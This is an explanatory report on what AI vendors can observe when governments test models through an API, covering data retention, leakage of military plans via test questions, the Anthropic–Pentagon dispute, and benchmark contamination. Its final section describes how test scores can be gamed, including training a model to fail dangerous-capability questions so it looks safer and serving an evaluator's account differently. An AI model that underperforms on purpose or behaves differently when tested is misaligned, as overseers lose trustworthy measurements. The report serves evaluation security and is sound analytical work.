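# What AI vendors can see when governments test their models through an API

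## What happens to a test question sent to a vendor's API

Governments test commercial AI models to find dangerous capabilities or to decide whether to buy them. The strongest models mostly run on computers that their developer (the vendor) owns or rents. Customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model over the internet and receive its answer. A government evaluator (a public body or a contractor acting for it) usually works the same way, so it sends its test questions to the company whose model it is testing.

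Suppose a defence test office wants to know whether a commercial model could help staff officers plan fuel and ammunition supplies. The team writes 400 questions and keeps them secret so that no model can have learned the answers in training. A script called an evaluation harness puts the same page of instructions before every question, sends each one to the vendor's API and scores the answers. Models often answer the same question differently on a second try, so the team runs the whole set five times, and the vendor's servers process 2,000 requests in total.

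### The path of one request

Along with the question, each request includes a key that identifies the paying account, the name of the model version, settings such as the maximum answer length, and the page of instructions. It may also include a label for the individual user. The sample code in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for customers of the GPT models, has a field for this label, called a safety identifier. The harness then encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. Someone who intercepts the traffic can see which company it goes to and roughly how much of it there is, but cannot read the question.

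TLS protects the request only until the first machine decrypts it, and that machine may not belong to the vendor. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe. A team may also reach a model through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon that offers other companies' models on its own platform. Who handles the text then depends on the service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, while Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

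The request now passes to software that checks the account, and to safety classifiers, which are automated systems that read requests or answers and flag suspected misuse. The classifiers probably won't flag a question about fuel consumption, but they may well flag one about how to disable a harbour's control system, and security tests include many questions of that kind. Vendors sometimes relax this step for evaluators who work closely with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber tests with the developers' classifiers switched off, to find out what the models could do without them. This reduces refusals, but it does not necessarily change what the vendor's servers record.

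Next the server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and computes the answer one token at a time. This produces intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of the prompt. All 2,000 requests begin with the same page of instructions, so the server can save time by storing and reusing the results for that page, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI may hold the keys and values in encrypted form on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, and deletes both soon after the cache expires. Everything in such a cache is derived from the prompt, but the cache does not contain the prompt as text.

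The answer returns to the harness over the encrypted connection. The vendor's systems write a record for billing and may write another to an abuse-monitoring log. On OpenAI's default settings, that log can include both the prompt and the answer.

If the team tests the model as an agent, which uses tools and works through a task in steps, the loop repeats many times for a single question. When the model calls a tool to open a file, the harness opens it on the evaluator's machine and sends the contents to the vendor in the next request, usually with the whole conversation so far. The vendor therefore receives the tools' output even when they run locally. Some tools also send data to third parties. Anthropic warns that when Claude fetches a web page, the site's publisher may keep the requested address and other details of the request under its own policies.

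### Why encryption does not hide the question

Encryption in transit hides text from everyone between the two endpoints, but whoever runs the model is one of those endpoints and can read it. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals the disk, but not from whoever has the key. OpenAI lets some customers hold that key themselves in an outside key-management service. This covers the data that OpenAI stores for its features, but the model must still work on readable text, because the server looks up each token in a table to find its numbers. Encrypted text would produce the wrong numbers and a useless answer.

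Some techniques aim to remove this limit. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of how such hardware affects speed and cost, concludes that, of the two, only trusted execution environments are currently practical for protecting language models. An ordinary API call uses neither, so the team in the example should assume that its 400 questions exist in readable form, at least briefly, on machines it does not control.

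### What the request leaves behind

The data that a request creates falls into four classes, and vendors' terms treat them differently.

| Class | Definition | In the 400-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The prompts, files and tool results sent to the model, and the answers it returns | The page of instructions, the questions, 2,000 answers |
| Application state | Data a vendor stores so that a feature can work | An uploaded question file, a saved conversation, a queued job |
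| Metadata | Data about a request other than its content | The defence office's account, the time, the model version, the number of tokens, the price |
| Derived signals | Data that software computes from content | A classifier's score, or the category of misuse it suspects |

Application state usually contains content, but it is a separate class because the customer's choice of features creates it, often without anyone on the team thinking of it as storage. If the team submits its questions as one batch job, for example, Anthropic retains the job for 29 days, and OpenAI keeps the job's state until the customer deletes it. OpenAI does the same with material in its hosted evaluation tool, which a test team might naturally use. A harness that sends single requests and stores the conversation on the team's side creates much less application state.

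Some of the text in a test request may not count as customer content. To make scoring easier, the team may require every answer in a fixed form, with a named field for each item it intends to grade. The description of that form is called a schema. OpenAI classes schemas as "system data", alongside billing information and usage statistics, rather than as customer content. Anthropic caches them separately from messages, for up to 24 hours after the last use, and tells its healthcare customers to keep patient information out of them. A defence evaluator would do well to keep sensitive details out of them too, because a field named "days_of_ammunition_left" reveals much of the question.

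A vendor can keep data derived from a question without keeping the question itself. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which the vendor does not store content after answering, subject to stated exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers to enforce its usage policy. Although one result reveals little, several hundred, combined with the account name and the time of each request, could show which parts of a test dealt with weapons or intrusion even after the vendor no longer has the questions.

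### Reading, storing, reviewing and training

An official who asks whether the vendor "sees" the test may be asking any of four things:

- Can the vendor's systems read the question while they process it?
- Does the vendor store it afterwards?
- May the vendor's staff look at it?
- May the vendor use it to train a model?

On an ordinary API, the answer to the question about reading is always yes. The answers to the other three depend on the product, the contract and sometimes the individual request, and they vary independently.

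Vendors give their plainest assurances about training. OpenAI has not used API data to train or improve its models since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic promises not to train on retained data without express permission. Neither promise rules out storing the data. Under its default terms, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar standard period for its API. An employee who reads a flagged question can also see what the test measures and act on it, even if no model trains on the text.

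A vendor can also store test questions without giving people routine access to them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models". According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained data by default. People can review it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers then reads it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Flags are rare for most businesses but may be routine for an evaluator whose questions deliberately probe knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons.

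Automated systems can also read content that the vendor does not store. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises zero data retention (ZDR) customers that OpenAI does not retain prompts or answers, that its staff cannot review them, and that it does not train on them unless the customer agrees. Automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction and send OpenAI a limited signal about any suspected misuse. The exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic has offered some customers temporary ZDR for several of its Covered Models, but real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

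Our test team therefore needs the vendor to answer four questions. If a cloud host or another intermediary decrypts the request, the team needs that company to answer them too.

### Who tests this way, and why

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI also helps other agencies test what they buy. Under a memorandum described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), it is working on evaluation methods for USAi, the platform federal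 agencies use to try out and adopt commercial models.

AISI does comparable work in Britain. According to the UK government, it tests leading systems before and after release and assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In the European Union, the Commission is responsible for this work, and its AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model through an API or by further technical means. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies these means, which can extend to the model's weights and the access that the vendor's own employees have. It also lets the Commission require a vendor to disable logging of the evaluation.

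Defence testers, by contrast, mostly want to know whether a model is fit for a military job. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, describes its policy as "commercial-first", so the models under test usually belong to someone else. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a common evaluation harness that would run on unclassified networks, classified clouds and machines with no outside connection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reported that they also wanted benchmarks for work up to top secret, built by a method that includes "gaming resistance".

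These bodies often get only an API because the alternative would hand over the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it without the vendor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers who restrict access for fear of theft and leaks, and evaluators who lack the information to do their work properly. The study concerns private evaluators. A government has more leverage, but the vendor has the same fear of losing the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

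Evaluators also have secrets to protect, sometimes including those of other organizations. CAISI compared Chinese and American models in 2025 using private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), a joint project of Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined, starts from the observation that testing exposes sensitive information on both sides. CAISI has since signed its own research agreement with OpenMined, which NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes as a way to test models while keeping the benchmarks confidential.

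An evaluator who has a model's weights can avoid the vendor by running the model on machines the evaluator owns or rents. CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that CAISI ran the model itself on cloud processors and that its tests included PortBench, an unpublished programming benchmark. CAISI also gave PortBench to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders can normally reach only through an API.

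## What test traffic reveals about military plans

A government evaluation team can work out most of what a vendor could learn from a test before sending any requests. The team takes one complete request as the harness would send it, including the parts that nobody typed for the test, and writes beside each part what a reader could conclude from it. It then does the same for the whole set, because a reader who has all the requests can compare them. The team should assume that this reader knows who owns the account and follows the news.

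### What each part of a request gives away

Writers who want realistic questions for the fuel and ammunition test are likely to borrow from plans and exercises they know, so a scenario that puts a brigade at a named port may show where planners think the brigade could go. Assumptions can be as informative as names. If every question allows three days without resupply, the vendor learns how long planners expect a unit to manage alone.

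Pasted documents contain details that the test doesn't need. A team asking about one table in a supply manual might also send the manual's distribution list, its revision date and the names of the army's stock-control systems. The team can avoid sending most of this by pasting only the table.

If the team tests the model as an agent, each request also includes the name, purpose and inputs of every tool the model may call. A tool named "reserve_rail_wagons" suggests that the office is considering a model that commits resources, not just one that gives advice. If the team copies these definitions from the real system to save time, the vendor receives an outline of the software that the model would connect to.

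Output formats are easier to overlook, but their field names can reveal a plan. Someone who saw only the fields "port_of_embarkation", "evacuees_by_nationality" and "landing_craft_trips", and no prompts or answers, could tell that they described a seaborne evacuation. OpenAI treats schemas as system data, so a customer's choice of storage region does not cover them. A European ministry that had chosen European storage could still have its field names stored on another continent. The team can call the fields "a1", "a2" and so on and explain them in the prompt, which counts as customer content. It should check that renaming the fields doesn't lower scores, since a model may take hints from their names.

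The vendor can link this traffic to its owner through the account. The names of projects, keys and user labels can also reveal what is being tested. A project called "Indian Ocean logistics pilot", for example, reveals the subject before anyone sends a question. Using a contractor's account hides the customer only if the contractor has several customers who might plausibly ask such questions. Support requests can also expose test questions. OpenAI counts these requests as system data, so if an engineer copies a failed question into a support ticket, the terms that cover prompts may no longer apply to it.

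Someone who cannot see the text of the requests can still learn something from their timing and volume. Two thousand requests in one evening, in five identical rounds, look like a test, while a few hundred varied requests a day during office hours look like staff at work. A sudden rise in requests during the week of a foreign crisis suggests that the two are connected. These clues are weak, because a budget deadline or a broken script could produce the same pattern. A team reveals less if it tests on a fixed schedule, regardless of the news.

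### When harmless questions become sensitive together

Items that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together, a problem security officials call classification by compilation. In the United States, section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. Officials may classify military plans and operations under the order if they can expect disclosure to damage national security.

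The rule is permissive, so a set of questions becomes classified only if someone with the authority to classify reviews it and decides that it should be. A reviewer who clears questions one at a time could approve all 400 and still release a set that an official would have classified. The reviewer needs to see the whole set, with its schemas and tool definitions, and preferably the questions from earlier tests on the same account, since the vendor may still have those. If the official classifies the set, the team needs classified hosting instead of an ordinary commercial API.

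Vendors have their own reasons to consider requests together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. Software that can recognize preparation for an attack in a series of innocent-looking questions could in principle also recognize preparation for a military operation. OpenAI does not claim to look for such preparation, and the limited safety signals it receives from zero-data-retention traffic may never reveal it to a person.

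### Twenty logistics questions

An invented example shows how quickly a vendor could infer a military plan from test questions. A government fears unrest in Madagascar and has a secret plan to bring home 3,000 of its citizens by sea, using Mauritius as a base. Its test office wants to know whether a model could help the planners, so it writes twenty questions based on the plan. The middle column of the table shows the original questions, and the right-hand column shows safer versions.

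| | As first written | With substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convert 900 tonnes of marine diesel to cubic metres. | Convert 660 tonnes. |
| 2 | How long does a ship at 15 knots take from Port Louis to Toamasina? | How long does a ship at 14 knots take to cover 620 nautical miles? |
| 3 | How likely is a cyclone on Madagascar's east coast in early October? | Using this invented storm record, how likely is a storm at Port Merrow in week 1? |
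| 4 | Plan three days of meals for 3,000 people, including 400 small children. | Plan them for 2,200 people, including 300 small children. |
| 5 | How much drinking water do 3,000 people need each day at 28 °C? | How much do 2,200 people need at 25 °C? |
| 6 | How many 50-seat buses can move 3,000 people in two days, at one trip a day? | How many can move 2,200 people? |
| 7 | How does heavy rain affect driving times on the RN2 from Antananarivo? | How does heavy rain affect driving times on the road described below? |
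| 8 | List the daylight high tides at Toamasina from 3 to 9 October. | From this invented tide table, list the daylight high tides on days 1 to 7. |
| 9 | How many trips does a landing craft for 120 people need to move 3,000? | How many does a craft for 90 people need to move 2,200? |
| 10 | How many flights do four Chinook helicopters need to move 600 people? | Four helicopters carry 30 people each. How many flights do they need to move 440? |
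| 11 | Translate "Have your passport ready" into French and Malagasy. | Translate it into ten languages, including French and Malagasy. |
| 12 | Sort this passenger list by nationality and family. | Sort this list of invented passengers. |
| 13 | Write a notice asking families to bring one bag per person. | Unchanged. |
| 14 | How many antimalarial tablets do 450 people need for three weeks? | How many tablets do 330 people need for three weeks, at one a day? |
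| 15 | Draft a customs letter for medical stores arriving in Mauritius. | Draft one for medical stores arriving in Port Alder. |
| 16 | Where should a passenger ship store rifle ammunition? | Unchanged. |
| 17 | Draw up ten days of shifts for 12 radio operators. | Draw up eight days of shifts for nine operators. |
| 18 | Move the 2nd Transport Battalion's leave from October to November. | Move Unit B's leave from month 1 to month 2. |
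| 19 | Which spare parts does our landing craft's engine need for ten days at sea? | Choose the parts from this invented list. |
| 20 | Draft a message telling relatives that flights home land on 11 October. | Draft one for flights that land on day 9. |

Someone who reads all twenty questions in the middle column can recover most of the plan, even though a shipping company, a charity or a student could have asked almost any one of them. The questions about ports and the road identify the route, and those about tides and flights home identify the week. Passports and relatives point to civilian passengers, while landing craft and ammunition point to an armed force that will collect them. The 450 courses of malaria tablets suggest how large that force is. Four questions include the number 3,000, so a reader can link them even if they arrive hours apart.

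The reader could still be wrong, because the same questions would suit an exercise. But if news of even a contingency plan got out, Madagascar's government would learn that a foreign state expects unrest there, and anyone who wanted to attack the convoy would know where to wait. An American official could apply the compilation rule to this set, since no single question reveals the plan.

### What the safer version hides and what it costs

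The office has replaced real ports with invented ones, dates with day numbers and the battalion's name with a letter. It has also changed the quantities, because a person with a map can often identify two ports from the exact distance between them. It can't invent a substitute for Malagasy in the translation task, so it hides the language among others. The office keeps the list that matches invented names to real ones on its own machines. It also has to make the same substitutions in the schema, the tool definitions and the names of uploaded files, since a single leftover "Toamasina" would reveal the real location.

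This version hides the place, the time and the unit, but a reader can still see that somebody is planning to evacuate about 2,200 people by sea. The office could use different numbers and places in every question, but then it could no longer test whether the model keeps a long plan consistent. It could also mix in questions about floods, exercises and troop rotations, but these would cost money and take time to write.

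The test also becomes less realistic, though some questions change more than others. Converting tonnes and drawing up shifts are as hard as before. The original road question tested whether the model knows the RN2, while the substitute tests whether it can use a description that someone else has written. If planners would rely on the model's own knowledge of Madagascar, the substitute cannot show whether that knowledge is any good. A good answer to the original helicopter question would allow for the weight a Chinook can lift in hot weather, but the substitute gives the capacity, so the model only has to divide. An invented passenger list lacks the misspelt names and missing birth dates of a real one unless the writer adds them. A model might also refuse a question about a real country but answer the same question about an invented one, and invented names can make a test easier to recognize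 as a test.

The office can measure part of this loss by running both versions of the questions on its own machines, using a model whose weights it holds, so that the originals never leave the building. If scores differed greatly on the road question but not on the shift question, that would show that only the road question depends on real places. The vendor's model may be more or less accurate about Madagascar than the local one, so the size of the difference will not transfer exactly. But the office can still identify the few questions to keep for a setting where the vendor cannot read them, and send the rest through the API.

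### What vendors have known about military use

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides the fullest public evidence of what a vendor learns about a military customer. This evidence concerns operational use, mostly on systems that Anthropic does not run, so it is poor evidence of what a vendor could infer from test questions sent to its own API. It does show other ways a vendor learns about military work.

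The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a family of Anthropic models for national security customers, through partners' platforms in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The limits on use are only contractual. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses before the Pentagon adopts it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

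However, Anthropic does respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and it can learn from them, because a customer who complains about a refusal usually has to explain what it was trying to do. The court order describes a civilian case from 2025, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude and the model refused some prompts. Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

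A conversation between two suppliers, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir, did most to start the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Claude was available through Palantir's software to officials following the raid. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in, and that the executive thought Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays the Wall Street Journal's version, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude had been used.

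Anthropic denied the Pentagon's account, telling Axios that it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The court order does not settle what the executive asked, because the government's record does not show whether the question was about Claude's abilities or the morality of the raid. Nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

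Anthropic did not learn of the raid from Claude's traffic in any of these accounts. It probably would not have needed to ask Palantir if it could have read the prompts. Even an evaluator that carefully removes sensitive details from its test questions should therefore tell its contractors what they may discuss with the vendor.

A customer can also disclose a plan by asking permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration in the California case that Anthropic's leaders had raised the idea of a procedure at a December 2025 meeting under which the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Albergotti recalls that Anthropic had refused exceptions to contractors working with federal law enforcement, for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. A vendor may learn more from such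 a request than from a week of prompts, because the customer has to state its purpose.

Without such requests, a vendor may know very little. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses Claude and other tools to help find targets. When asked about Claude's part in the strike, Amodei said "we don’t know exactly how these models were used," Manson and Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. He still thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection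 is fair unless someone at the Pentagon had told him, in which case Anthropic was relying on its customer's word.

OpenAI reached a different agreement, for classified use, on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes the terms. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI's red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It expects the safety systems, including classifiers, to let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop".

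The company does not say what the classifiers record, who receives the results or which conversations its cleared staff can read. Cleared employees may handle secrets, but they still work for the vendor. An evaluator who tests a model inside this deployment should ask whether test prompts pass through the same classifiers and reach the same people. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information reported.

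### Should a vendor see what the military does?

American officials argue that a supplier should have no say in military operations, and they worry about suppliers who ask questions. Michael explained this worry in his account of the Maduro affair, reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He feared that in the next raid a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software and put troops at risk, and the Pentagon had no alternative ready. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a broader claim in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank with a similar view, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it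 reserves control over lawful uses.

Much of this objection is to a vendor's influence, which does not depend on what the vendor can see. The two courts that ruled on the dispute disagreed about how much that influence matters. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.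 United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November, after Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. This reasoning did not require the court to find a remote switch. It makes the Pentagon's own tests of each new version an important protection, but they protect less if the vendor already knows the questions. The California court, which doubted that Anthropic would sabotage anything, also pointed to these tests, saying the government had not explained why they would fail to catch a hidden bias.

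One argument for letting vendors see more is that they could check whether customers keep to agreed limits. If a contract forbids mass surveillance and the vendor cannot see any use, it has to trust the customer to report its own breach. OpenAI's defence of its agreement relies on this point. The speed of military operations adds to the worry. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Manson and Chang that human approval at such speed could become a "rubber stamp". A vendor may also know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare partly because its own tests had persuaded it that Claude was not reliable enough.

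Albergotti answers with a comparison to a fighter jet maker, which warns that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force but does not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works for reliability but less well for surveillance, where the model may do exactly what the user wants and the harm falls on someone else.

Vendor visibility is a real but clumsy check. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which is close to the interruption the Pentagon fears. A vendor may also hesitate to accuse a customer that pays it large sums. Inspectors general, courts and legislative committees answer to the public, unlike vendors, but they often learn of classified misuse late.

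Vendors have a considerably weaker case for seeing a government's tests than for seeing its actual use of the model. A test question about choosing targets does not kill anyone, and a vendor who saw it could not tell whether the evaluator was checking that the model refuses or planning to use it to choose targets. Still, testing a forbidden use might be the earliest sign that a customer intends to break the agreement. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could tell the vendor in advance which kinds of restricted use it will test, but keep the questions private.

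## How exposed test questions can distort later results

A vendor may learn how to pass a test even if it learns nothing about military plans from the questions. If the vendor uses the defence office's 400 logistics questions while building its next model, that model may score well on them without being much better at planning supplies. The office could then buy the model for a job it can't do.

Exposed questions mostly distort later tests. A model's weights do not change while it answers, so a finished model cannot learn from the questions it is given. The first results from a new set are therefore fairly safe, unless the vendor recognizes the evaluator and treats its requests differently as they arrive. The risk is greater when the office runs the same 400 questions on the vendor's next model, which it will want to do because reusing them is the easiest way to see whether the model has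 improved.

### How far a score can rise

Suppose a model would answer a share p of the questions correctly if the vendor had never seen any of them. The vendor has in fact made use of a share e of the questions, and the model now answers those correctly at a different rate, q. The office measures the average of the two groups:

score = (1 − e)p + eq = p + e(q − p)

If a model's true rate (p) is 0.40, the exposed share of the test (e) is 0.5, and the model's rate on exposed questions (q) is 0.90, it gets 80 of the 200 unexposed questions and 180 of the 200 exposed ones right in the 400-question test. That makes 260 correct answers, a score of 0.65. A rival with a true rate of 0.55 and no advantage from exposed questions would score ten percentage points lower, even though its true rate is higher.

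The size of the error depends on how much room the model has to improve. If half the questions have been exposed, a model that already answers 85% correctly can gain at most 7.5 points by memorizing them. The error can be much larger on hard tests, where scores start low.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, the vendor may prefer a low score. If it trains the model to refuse or fail the exposed questions, q falls below p and the score makes the model look safer than it is. With q at 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the score is 0.25, even though the model can do 40% of the tasks.

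The formula assumes that the exposed questions are as hard as the rest, which is reasonable if the team chose them at random. It also assumes that exposure doesn't affect scores on the other questions. This second assumption is weaker, because training on 200 questions about fuel may well raise scores on 200 similar ones. Even scores on the half that the vendor never saw could therefore overstate how well the model would do in a real headquarters.

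### From a stored question to a misleading score

A vendor could turn stored questions into a misleading score in several ways, and some of them require it to store very little.

| What the vendor does | What it has to keep | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on the questions | The full text of the questions | High scores on those questions |
| Trains on synthetic copies | A sample of questions, for as long as it takes to generate copies | Higher scores on similar questions, including some it never saw |
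| Chooses training data or a model version by the questions | The questions and a way to grade answers, or just a list of their subjects | A model that happens to suit this test |
| Patches only the weaknesses that the questions reveal | A few failed questions, or an engineer's notes on them | Fewer failures of exactly the kind tested |
| Recognizes the evaluator's account and serves it differently | The name of the account | A score for a model that other customers do not get |

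To train on the questions, the vendor also needs correct answers, which the test harness does not send. It could get them from experts or a stronger model. If the testing team uses one of the vendor's own models to grade the test, it accidentally supplies them, because every grading request contains the marking guide. The grading model should therefore run outside that vendor's systems. Researchers have found public test questions in the training data of many models, but those questions could have come from web pages rather than API logs. None of the studies described below shows a vendor training on questions taken from its logs.

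Synthetic copies of test questions are harder to trace, because a vendor can use a program to change the names and numbers in each question and then delete the original. An ordinary 30-day log retention period is plenty of time to do this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could benefit from test prompts in this way without training on them directly. It could also adjust how much of each kind of data goes into training, based on the mix of subjects in the prompts. The paper doesn't document a case of either practice.

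A developer can also use exposed questions to choose which version of a model to release, which requires no training on them. It usually has several candidates, each slightly better at different things. Suppose ten candidates would all answer 40% of logistics questions correctly in the long run, but differ by chance in which of the office's 400 they get right. The best of the ten would score about 44% on average, and the extra four points would disappear on new questions. Real candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the gain would probably be smaller. Singh and colleagues documented this kind of selection on a public leaderboard, where Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard supplied those scores, whereas a developer using logged questions would have to grade the answers itself. A contract that only forbids training on the questions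 might not prevent a developer from using them to choose a version.

If a test shows that a model forgets the time it takes to unload a ship, the vendor might patch that failure by adding training examples about unloading ships. The fault would not appear in the next test, although the model would still forget the time it takes to unload a train. Vendors do fix problems that customers report, as Anthropic did when its model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That was an ordinary repair, with no sign that Anthropic was trying to improve a score.

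Account recognition is the only one of these methods that can distort the first result, and a promise not to store prompts does not prevent it. A vendor that recognizes the evaluator's account could give its requests more computing time or send them to a slightly different version of the model. Developers have openly switched off their classifiers for AISI's cyber tests, which shows that they can treat an evaluator's requests differently.

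Anthropic has also routed requests by their content. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5 refused some questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on a set of graduate science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 didn't, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The gap shows how much a score can depend on which model answers, though this wasn't cheating, because Anthropic disclosed the policy and applied it to everyone.

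The closest documented problem is a mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard they studied was the one the public could reach through the API. The leaderboard has since tightened its rules, and Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a score for an early release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

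### What test prompts were worth on Chatbot Arena

That leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, provides the best evidence of what test traffic is worth to a vendor. Anyone can type a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a competitor of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B). Singh and colleagues studied two million of these comparisons and other records of the site, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories between January 2024 and April 2025. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later appeared in the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

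Each battle sends the user's prompt to both models. A company that serves its own model through an API can therefore keep every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often had to ask the site for a 20% share of those prompts. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all prompts, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. Entering more versions brings in more prompts. Cohere, where many of the study's authors work, raised its share from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

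Old prompts are useful to a vendor only if they resemble future ones. Researchers examined 197,217 single-turn Arena conversations that reached Cohere through its API between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. A government that reuses a fixed test set sends every question again, so each question in the vendor's log is a much better guide to the next test than an Arena prompt was to later Arena prompts.

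To see how such data could affect a model, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples from Arena battles. They then tested all three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

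| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

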